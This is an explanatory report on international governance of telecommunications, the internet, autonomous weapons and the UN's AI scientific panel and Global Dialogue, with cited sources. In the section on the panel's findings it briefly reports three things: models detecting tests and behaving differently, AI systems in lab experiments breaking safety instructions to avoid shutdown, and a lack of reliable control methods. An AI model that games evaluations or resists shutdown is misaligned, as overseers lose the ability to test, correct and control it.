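The ITU's strongest rules concern radio. The Radio Regulations, a binding treaty that governments revise every three or four years, divide the radio spectrum into bands and allocate each band to certain uses, such as broadcasting, satellites or aviation. Governments license transmitters within those bands and can register them with the ITU, which gives a station a claim to protection from interference by later ones. In November 2015, the same month ICAO adopted its tracking standard, the ITU's members set aside a band in which satellites could pick up aircraft position signals.

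The ITU cannot punish a state that breaks these rules, but a state that ignores the allocations will suffer interference as well as cause it. This deterrent is weaker when the interference goes one way. Italian radio stations have disturbed broadcasts in Slovenia and Croatia for decades, despite repeated complaints.

Governments used the ITU to agree on how to split the revenue from international telephone calls. Most countries' telephone companies were state monopolies, so the officials at an ITU conference often represented the network's owner. The modern version of the International Telecommunication Regulations, the treaty on these services, dates from 1988, shortly before many governments began to privatise their telephone companies.

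### Why the internet went elsewhere

The internet grew out of a network that the US Defense Department funded. Its basic protocols, TCP/IP, break data into packets and deliver them across separate networks, and the department's network switched to them in 1983. The ITU and the International Organization for Standardization backed a rival set of protocols, and in 1990 even the US government began to require its agencies to buy products that used them. But TCP/IP already worked and cost nothing to adopt, while the rival protocols were late and complicated, and by the mid-1990s TCP/IP had won.

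The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which began meeting in 1986, maintains most of these protocols. Anyone can join, and people take part as individuals, though most work for companies. An engineer posts a draft, others criticise it on a public mailing list, and the working group's chair decides whether there is "rough consensus", meaning the group has dealt with the serious objections even if some people still disagree. The IETF publishes the result free of charge but cannot make anyone use it.

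The internet needs central lists of names and addresses so that no two computers share a public address and no two organisations own the same domain. Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, kept these lists for years under American government contracts. In 1997 the Internet Society and others proposed an arrangement with a formal role for the ITU, but the US government objected. In 1998 the US Commerce Department instead recognised a new non-profit corporation in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). ICANN coordinates top-level domains such as .org and .ke and allocates blocks of addresses to five regional registries. Governments advise it through a committee, but its board can reject their advice.

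| Body | Who decides | What happens to those who do not follow |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Governments, on experts' advice | Other states may refuse their aircraft |
| ITU, for radio | Governments | They cause and suffer interference |
| IETF | Engineers, by rough consensus | Their equipment may not connect |
| ICANN | A board drawn from industry, users and technical groups | They lose contracts to run domains |

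### From Tunis to Dubai

At the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, Brazil, China, Iran and others objected that a corporation under contract to one government controlled a resource that every country used. They wanted intergovernmental oversight, but the United States refused to give up its role. The compromise in Tunis left ICANN unchanged and promised "enhanced cooperation" among governments, which each side interpreted in its own way. It also created the Internet Governance Forum, which is open to anyone but cannot make binding decisions.

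The dispute resumed in December 2012, when the ITU's members met in Dubai to revise the 1988 telecommunication regulations. Russia, China and several Arab states had proposed giving governments equal rights to manage internet names and addresses, but withdrew the proposal. Many developing countries had more practical concerns, such as fraud, the price of mobile roaming and the loss of telephone revenue to internet services. The United States and its allies wanted the treaty limited to traditional telecommunications because they feared that broader wording would help governments justify censorship.

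The final treaty did not mention the internet by name, but it included articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, which opponents thought a government could use to control content. A separate, non-binding resolution addressed the ITU's part in the internet's growth. *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution* (Ermert, 2012) reported from Dubai that the chairman asked for a show of support during a late-night session, then treated the resolution as adopted, and that delegates argued about whether they had just voted.

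Of the 144 delegations entitled to vote, 89 signed the treaty and 55 did not. ARTICLE 19 (2012), a free-expression group, noted that the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain were among those that did not sign. Some of the 55 rejected the treaty outright, while others wanted to consult their capitals first. The ITU explained that the 1988 rules would still apply to states that stayed out and to their relations with the new treaty's parties. A commentary in CircleID (2012) argued that the states that did not sign handled most internet traffic and that the ITU might have lost its tradition of consensus. The way the internet worked did not change after Dubai.

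### The review of December 2025

American control became harder to defend in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the United States spied on internet traffic. The next year the US government offered to give up its oversight of ICANN's lists, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. Its contract with ICANN ended in October 2016. This resolved the main complaint of 2005 but did not give other governments the control they had asked for.

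The General Assembly returned to the question at its twenty-year review of the summit. In the final negotiations, governments argued over a proposal for a separate segment for governments at the Internet Governance Forum. Members of the G77, a large group of developing countries, complained that governments and companies in rich countries increasingly made decisions that affected them, according to Global Partners Digital (2025). The European Union and others defended the forum's open format.

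Members adopted the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) by consensus on 17 December. It makes the forum permanent, with a secretariat inside the UN, and affirms that governance must remain "global and multi‑stakeholder". It calls for a dialogue among governments in which everyone else can take part, rather than a meeting for governments alone. The forum still cannot make binding decisions. The next review is due in 2035. The ITU still runs the summit's yearly follow-up meeting, which in July 2026 was held in Geneva in the same week as the UN's first dialogue on AI governance, as IISD reported.

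### Who should make the rules

ICAO also depends on engineers, many of them from industry, so expertise alone does not explain the difference between aviation and the internet. Governments controlled access to their airspace before international airlines became a large business, and officials can inspect an aircraft when it lands, whereas an email crosses borders in packets that no official has approved. By the time most governments took an interest in the internet, its users already had rules that worked, and a country that chose different ones would only have cut itself off from the network.

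Supporters of a larger government role argue that this history should not settle the matter permanently. ICANN remains subject to American law, and most of the people who can spend years in IETF working groups come from large companies in rich countries. Only 23% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 94% in high-income countries.

Voluntary standards can also spread very slowly. The IETF published a new addressing system, IPv6, in the 1990s because the old one was running out of addresses, yet only about half of Google's users connect with it today. In 2008 Pakistan's telephone company accidentally diverted YouTube traffic from much of the world for about two hours while trying to block the site in Pakistan. Engineers have since developed ways to prevent many such errors, but each network decides whether to use them and gains little by protecting others, whereas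 ICAO can at least set a date for countries to adopt its standards.

The main argument against intergovernmental control of the internet's address system is that many of the governments involved would be ones that censor their own citizens, and they might use the body to make censorship more acceptable abroad. They can already censor at home without a treaty, as China does by filtering foreign websites and other governments do by shutting down networks during protests. Governments could also use control of the address system against each other. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's .ru domain. ICANN refused, saying that its job was to keep the internet working and that it had no authority to impose sanctions.

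The case for government rules is therefore stronger for problems like misdirected traffic, where one network operator's carelessness harms others, than for the lists of names and addresses, which already work.

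## Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Common rules for aviation and the internet spread because almost every country gains when its systems work with everyone else's. Armies have no such reason to accept limits on autonomous weapons. Governments decided in 2013 to discuss these weapons in Geneva, and in November 2026 they agreed to draft a text on them but did not settle whether it will be legally binding.

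### What counts as autonomous

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone activates it. The user decides where and when it operates and what kind of target it looks for. The weapon's sensors and software then determine which target it hits and when.

Navies have relied on such weapons for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American warships have carried since 1980, can detect and shoot at an incoming missile on its own, because the missile may arrive before a sailor can react. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett* mistakenly fired at decoy chaff from the battleship *Missouri*, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*. Few governments want to ban these guns, since they mostly shoot at missiles over open sea and the crew can switch them off.

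The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives onto it. It finds enemy radars by detecting their signals. Its operators choose the area and the type of radar, but they may not know which radar it will hit or who will be nearby.

Small attack drones in Ukraine are harder still to classify. Jamming often cuts the radio link to the pilot, so many drones now have software that steers them over the last few hundred metres to a target the pilot has marked. Most definitions exclude these drones because a human has chosen the target. With different software, the same drone could search a field for anyone who looks like a soldier, which would make it an autonomous weapon aimed at people. An inspector could not tell the two versions apart from the outside. The second version's software would also have to recognise soldiers who are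 wounded or surrendering, whom the laws of war protect.

### A convention that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. The convention is a framework and has no inspectors. Its rules on weapons are in five protocols, which states accept separately. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

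The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus and last adopted a protocol in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

Yet members agreed to ban blinding lasers under the same rule in 1995. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the idea in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then brought together doctors, lawyers and military experts, who described an injury that no surgeon could repair. Several countries were developing such lasers, and a Chinese company had begun offering one for sale. The United States opposed a ban until September 1995, when its Defense Department changed its policy. Members adopted the protocol the next month, before any army had used the weapons widely, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026.

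Armies gave up fairly little under the laser ban. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so they could keep the much more useful lasers that measure distances and guide bombs. Autonomy has greater military value than blinding lasers, especially where jamming makes remote control unreliable, and a government that gave it up would worry more about an enemy that kept it.

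### From discussion to a draft

In 2013 a UN human rights expert, Christof Heyns, called for a pause in the development of autonomous weapons, and a coalition of campaign groups, now called Stop Killer Robots, began to push for a ban. CCW members held informal meetings each year from 2014 to 2016. They then created a Group of Governmental Experts, which any member can attend. Its first session, planned for August 2017, did not take place because some governments had not paid their dues. The group first met that November.

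In 2019 the members endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under these, international humanitarian law (which governs conduct in war) applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should review the legality of new weapons before deploying them. The principles do not prohibit any weapon or specify how much control a human must have. At the 2021 review conference many states wanted to start treaty negotiations, but the United States, Russia and India were among those that refused.

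Members compromised in 2023 by asking the group to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations commented. Under its two tiers, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, for example because users could not predict or limit the effects, and would regulate all others through measures such as limits on targets, area and time.

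The group spent thirty days in formal meetings on the text over three years, and progress was not always steady. Early in 2026, some participants complained that the draft no longer included wording on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The convention's annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

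On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its elements by consensus. They describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, excluding cases in which a person has decided on the specific target and the timing. Under the elements, states should operate these weapons under a responsible human command, restrict the types of target, the duration and the area, and be able to stop a weapon where feasible.

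Delegations disagreed about what they had achieved. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the French delegate said the elements contained both tiers. Austria's delegate complained that a few states had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute. The ICRC thought the group had restated general principles of existing law without agreeing on the content of any ban or restriction. It noted that the final version left out a ban on unpredictable weapons, even though the ban had wide support.

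### The votes in New York

Meanwhile, Austria and other supporters of a treaty took the issue to the General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution. Each autumn since 2023, the Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members can vote on disarmament questions, has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons, which the full Assembly then votes on.

| First Committee vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
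|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A UN report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York, open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | A move to negotiations on an instrument |

Support stayed high as the requests became more demanding. But the United States, which voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, has voted against since. On 29 October 2026 Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea also voted against, and China abstained. The votes also make the treaty look closer than it is, because a government can support negotiations on "an instrument" without wanting a binding one. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted fewer states in favour of a binding instrument than had voted in favour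 in October.

### The decision of November 2026

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes how Russia held up the opening of the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva on 16 November in a dispute over observers' rights. The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They had three proposals for the expert group's next task, and the result differed from all of them.

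| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair of the committee on new weapons | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

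Most states initially backed Schialer's proposal. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed through the last night of closed talks. On Friday afternoon the draft still provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol". Supporters of a treaty then retreated step by step to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty, but the adopted wording is consistent with this account.

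The official record is the conference's final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes it in detail. In 2027 and 2028 the experts must draft, by consensus, an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons, and how states should implement them. The experts will also consider whether that law needs to be codified or developed further. Their report to the members' 2028 meeting must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

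*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The claim has some merit, since the experts must now write an instrument and not just a list of elements for one. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The United States and Russia can still block a protocol, either in the expert group or at the meeting that receives its report.

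### Why governments disagree

The United States favours a non-binding text partly because governments could apply it at once, without waiting for ratification, and revise it as technology and tactics change. It also argues that well-designed autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. In 2023 it launched a voluntary declaration on military uses of AI. More than fifty governments have endorsed the declaration, which supports the argument about speed, but Russia, China and India have not.

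Russia goes further. Its delegate said in September that existing humanitarian law fully covers these weapons and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. Russia still wants to keep the discussion in the CCW and considers talks elsewhere counterproductive. The CCW decides by consensus, which gives Russia a good reason to prefer it.

China has said since 2018 that it could support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. But its definition includes only weapons that nobody could stop after launch and that could learn to act in ways their users did not expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would hardly restrict China's own programmes. In September its delegate supported further development of rules but asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate.

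India voted against the 2023 resolution. It wants more time for discussion and warns that rules could stigmatise a technology with legitimate uses. Its ambassador told other delegations that states "inhabit different security realities". India has border disputes with China and Pakistan.

The states that want a treaty say that general principles are too vague for machines. Humanitarian law requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm, but it does not specify how long a weapon may search unsupervised or how much its user must know about the place it will strike. Austria fears that each army will answer such questions differently. The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. In August 2026, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in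 a joint appeal that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as quoted in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Campaign groups add that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible when a machine kills the wrong person, because the commander did not choose the victim and the programmer did not decide where the weapon would be used. Under the experts' elements, responsibility cannot pass to a machine, but a court would still have to work out which person is responsible.

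The claim that autonomous weapons protect civilians is difficult to test. A machine does not fire out of fear or revenge, and it might follow a narrow instruction more reliably than an exhausted soldier. But shared software may also repeat one mistake across a thousand drones. Armies publish little about how these weapons perform in combat, so outsiders cannot compare them with human soldiers.

### Leaving the room

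Supporters of a treaty could negotiate without the states that object. Governments have done this twice after disappointing results in the CCW.

In May 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons. That October, at the end of a conference in Ottawa, the Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy surprised other governments by inviting them back to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines before the end of 1997. They negotiated the text in Oslo, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for Korea, and got none of them. In December 1997, fourteen months after the invitation, 122 states signed the treaty.

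Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, followed a similar course. CCW members failed to agree to start negotiations in November 2006. Norway began a separate process three months later, and states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. In 2011 the CCW produced a weaker draft that the main military powers could accept. Many states that had joined the ban blocked it because it would have made some cluster munitions legitimate again.

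Both treaties were quicker and stricter than anything the CCW was likely to produce. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and leftover explosives fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to nine a day in 2013, though they later rose with the wars in Syria, Ukraine and elsewhere. The ban also influenced some non-members. The United States never joined, but it used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after 1991.

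Russia, China and India did not join either treaty, and this became a serious weakness once Russia laid mines across much of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty. Under the landmine treaty, a country at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not provide for.

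A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face this problem sooner. Ukraine and Russia are already using increasingly autonomous drones against each other, and the countries on Russia's border are unlikely to give up a weapon that Russia keeps. Compliance would also be harder to verify. Inspectors can watch a government blow up its mines, but a software update could restore a function that the government had promised to remove.

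A treaty's main benefit might be the pressure it puts on governments and companies that stay outside it, as happened with landmines. A ban on weapons that target people would be the best candidate, because the moral argument for it is simple and it would not prohibit the Phalanx. Armies would still have to give up more than they did under the laser ban.

Negotiations could also start in the General Assembly, where a majority can open them. It did so for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017 and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol, though the states there might still insist on consensus.

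Some supporters of a treaty want to stay in the CCW. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate in September but warned against moving the talks, because the convention brings together states with very different military technology. Løvold, however, concludes from the November result that serious states will have to look elsewhere. The expert group meets again on 1 March 2027. Governments that start a separate process before its 2028 report would give Russia and the United States an easy excuse to abandon the Geneva talks.

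## The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies to deal with non-military artificial intelligence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess existing research for governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaign groups. Neither body can make rules. The Assembly's members agreed to both without a vote, but in November 2026 a Russian resolution supporting them passed a committee by only 79 votes to 57.

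### From an advisory body to a resolution

Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), examined which of the UN's 193 member states had taken part in each of seven international initiatives on AI governance. Seven states had taken part in all of them, 118 in none, and the other 68 in some.

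The seven initiatives were the OECD's AI principles, the G20's AI principles, declarations by the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, declarations from the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, and the Council of Europe group that drafted a treaty. This choice partly determined the result, since only G7 countries can issue a G7 statement and no more than seven states could therefore have taken part in all seven. The advisers also left out UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and the General Assembly's own resolutions, which nearly every state had endorsed. But most of the 118 countries that took part in none of the seven are poorer, and they were absent from Bletchley and Seoul, where governments first negotiated statements about the dangers of frontier AI.

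Later writers often dropped these qualifications. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cited the UN's trade and development agency for the claim that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". By then every UN member could attend the Dialogue.

The advisory body made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for data and an AI office in the UN secretariat. It did not propose a new agency. Three days after the report came out, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they promised to set up the panel and the dialogue. As for the fund, they asked the Secretary-General only for ideas on how to pay for one.

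The Compact was an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. On the day of adoption, Russia tried to amend the Pact by adding a paragraph about non-interference in countries' internal affairs. Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Members then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote.

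The two countries with the strongest AI industries both supported UN work at this stage. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, and more than 120 other states backed it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). That July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, also without a vote.

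Spain and Costa Rica then led the negotiations on how the panel and the dialogue would work. The Assembly adopted their text, resolution 79/325, on 26 August 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*). Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still wanted more help for developing countries. The European Union welcomed the consensus (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The United States let the AI resolution pass without a vote, though at the same meeting it requested one on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics.

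### How the panel works

Guterres recommended 40 of the more than 2,600 candidates who applied through an open call, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly then voted on the list as a whole. The resolution allows no more than two members from any country. The 40 come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, and eight are from Africa.

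Members serve for three years, until 11 February 2029, in their personal capacity rather than as representatives of their governments or employers. This does not remove every conflict of interest. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained on the list of members because, its delegate said, the Russian nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Some members came from technology companies, including Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese of the software company Salesforce.

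The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped pioneer deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. UN staff act as its secretariat, and donors help pay for its work. Donations can stop at any time, and a donor with a large AI industry would have a stake in what the panel finds.

The panel must write an annual report that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a phrase the IPCC also uses. Members can write, for example, that most governments lack the staff to judge a frontier model, but not that governments should license such models. This distinction is hard to maintain. In their first report, members wrote that national and regional AI safety institutes "may help", and that a global fund for AI, which Guterres had proposed, may help too.

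The panel's members decide the content of their report without government approval, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The report carries a notice that it reflects "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. The members could therefore publish it less than five months after their appointment. But a government that dislikes a finding can dismiss it more easily than one in an IPCC summary, because no government agreed to the text. In February the British delegate asked the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

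### What the panel reported

The panel briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. The United Nations (2026) announced that a full report would follow in 2027.

The panel found that AI has progressed quickly. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that researchers chose because they were hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but the capacity to develop it is concentrated in two countries.

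| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |

On these figures, China had a fifth of the United States' computing power but produced about three fifths as many notable models. Companies produced 91% of the notable models. Private firms therefore mostly decide what safeguards to use and when a model is safe to release.

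Much of the report concerns how little outsiders can verify about AI systems. IAEA inspectors take their own samples, but government experts on AI mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. The tests are also becoming less reliable, because a model may have memorised the answers during training or may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel concluded that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes.

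When the report came out, Bengio put it more cautiously, saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This leaves open how likely such harm is. Ressa went further than the report and said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high.

The panel calls its central problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but AI develops so quickly that the evidence may arrive after the chance to use it has passed. One of the panel's own figures gives an idea of the size of the problem. It cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The growth over a year is then

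growth = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will be about three to eight times as great by the time the next yearly report appears. In July the panel expected that AI agents would "soon" complete programming tasks that take people days or weeks. By December the best models were often finishing tasks of a day or more. The ozone negotiators also had to act before the science was complete, but CFCs did not change from one assessment to the next.

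The panel plans to publish short briefs on particular topics between its yearly reports. These may help with speed, but some of the gaps the panel describes are in the research itself. Most studies of AI's effects come from rich, English-speaking countries, and economists have mainly studied large firms and formal jobs. Findings differ even among rich countries. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while a Danish study found almost no effect on jobs, hours or pay. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the comparison does not prove it, because the American figure covers only young workers and the Danish study looked at workers more generally.

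The United Nations report notes that dozens of instruments meant to build ethics and human rights into AI systems already exist. But a few companies account for most of them, and the instruments rarely measure how well they work in practice.

### The other report that Bengio leads

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The report overlaps with the UN panel's work, but governments have different roles in the two projects.

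| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | The governments at the Bletchley summit | The General Assembly |
| Who writes it | About 100 experts, under the chair | The 40 members |
| What governments do | About 30 countries name advisers, who comment on drafts | They vote on the list of members |
| Who settles the text | The chair | The members, by broad consensus |
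| Subject | What general-purpose AI can do, its risks, and how to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all AI outside the military field |
| Who provides the secretariat | The British government | The UN |

The safety report is narrower, so it can examine each risk in more depth. The UN panel must also cover health, farming, jobs, human rights and children, in a text that 40 people from very different disciplines can accept. The panel justifies its existence by pointing out that other assessments are limited in geography, subject or continuity, and that it is the only permanent UN body tasked with regularly assessing AI. For a government that had no adviser on the safety report, this may matter more than depth of analysis.

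Because Bengio leads both, the two reports are less likely to contradict each other by accident. For the same reason, any agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

### The Dialogue

The Global Dialogue held its first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The Assembly had scheduled it alongside AI for Good, the ITU's yearly summit. For 2027, the Assembly chose to hold the meeting in New York alongside a UN forum on science and technology, according to the resolution text in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Holding the meetings next to existing events saves money, since many ministers and experts are already there. More than thirty of the panel's members were due in Geneva to present their findings.

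The resolution gives the Dialogue a broad agenda that includes safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity between countries, the social and cultural effects of AI, human rights and human oversight, open-source software, and ways to make different countries' rules compatible. But each meeting formally produces only a summary by the co-chairs. Governments do not have to accept the summary, so it commits them to nothing, and no single state can block it the way Russia and the United States can block a text on autonomous weapons.

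The second meeting could produce more than a summary. Its co-chairs are supposed to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance, which would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The understandings would not be binding, but governments would have to negotiate them and so have a reason to start arguing about the wording well in advance.

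### The American objection

The Trump administration came to oppose the whole project soon after the Assembly approved it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

On 12 February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the panel's members. Its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and the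 European allies of the United States voted in favour (Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026)). The other 72 member states did not vote.

The legal part of the objection is weak. Article 13 of the Charter requires the Assembly to initiate studies that promote international cooperation in economic, social and other fields, and a scientific assessment is such a study. The panel has no power over anyone, so it cannot "regulate or stifle" a technology, as the American delegate feared it might. The objection makes more sense as a worry that the panel's reports could lead to soft law, which sometimes becomes binding, as it did for trade in hazardous chemicals. The United States has the most to lose if 193 states write the rules, because its companies lead the field.

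The states that welcomed the panel want different things from it. The G77 has called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that give developing countries a fair say in AI governance, and it regards training, computing power and access to technology as central. The European Union stresses the panel's scientific independence and wants companies, researchers and campaign groups to take part in the Dialogue alongside governments.

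China asked in February that the panel treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, describes a Chinese statement of October 2026, the "Xiong'an Vision", which favours rules centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. Open-source cooperation also suits China commercially, since Chinese companies publish many of the best models that anyone can download. However, China is also setting up its own AI organisation, WAICO.

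Neither body's mandate covers military uses of AI, which made it easier for governments to agree on the two bodies. The First Committee discusses those uses separately, as it does autonomous weapons. In November 2025 it approved, by large majorities, two resolutions on the military risks of AI, one of them focused on nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States opposed both resolutions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

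### The vote of November 2026

Russia submitted its own AI resolution to the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and gives every member state a vote. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) describes the resolution as supporting the panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Its 13 paragraphs leave out military uses and include a commitment to respect human rights throughout an AI system's life, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). They also warn against letting a small group of companies and states monopolise AI and call for wider access for developing countries (WEK's *Российская резолюция об искусственном интеллекте одобрена во Втором комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026)).

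Little of this is new or radical, yet 57 states voted against it on 24 November. They included members of the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, Norway and Switzerland, all of which had welcomed the panel in February. Kommersant and WEK report 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47.

Most of the objections EconoTimes lists concern procedure. The European Union, for which Ireland spoke, objected that the text did not keep to a commitment made earlier. It also saw the resolution as an attempt to steer a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance of that process. That process is probably the coming review of the Global Digital Compact. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote itself showed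 there was no consensus. The United States also objected to the content, saying the draft favoured particular technologies.

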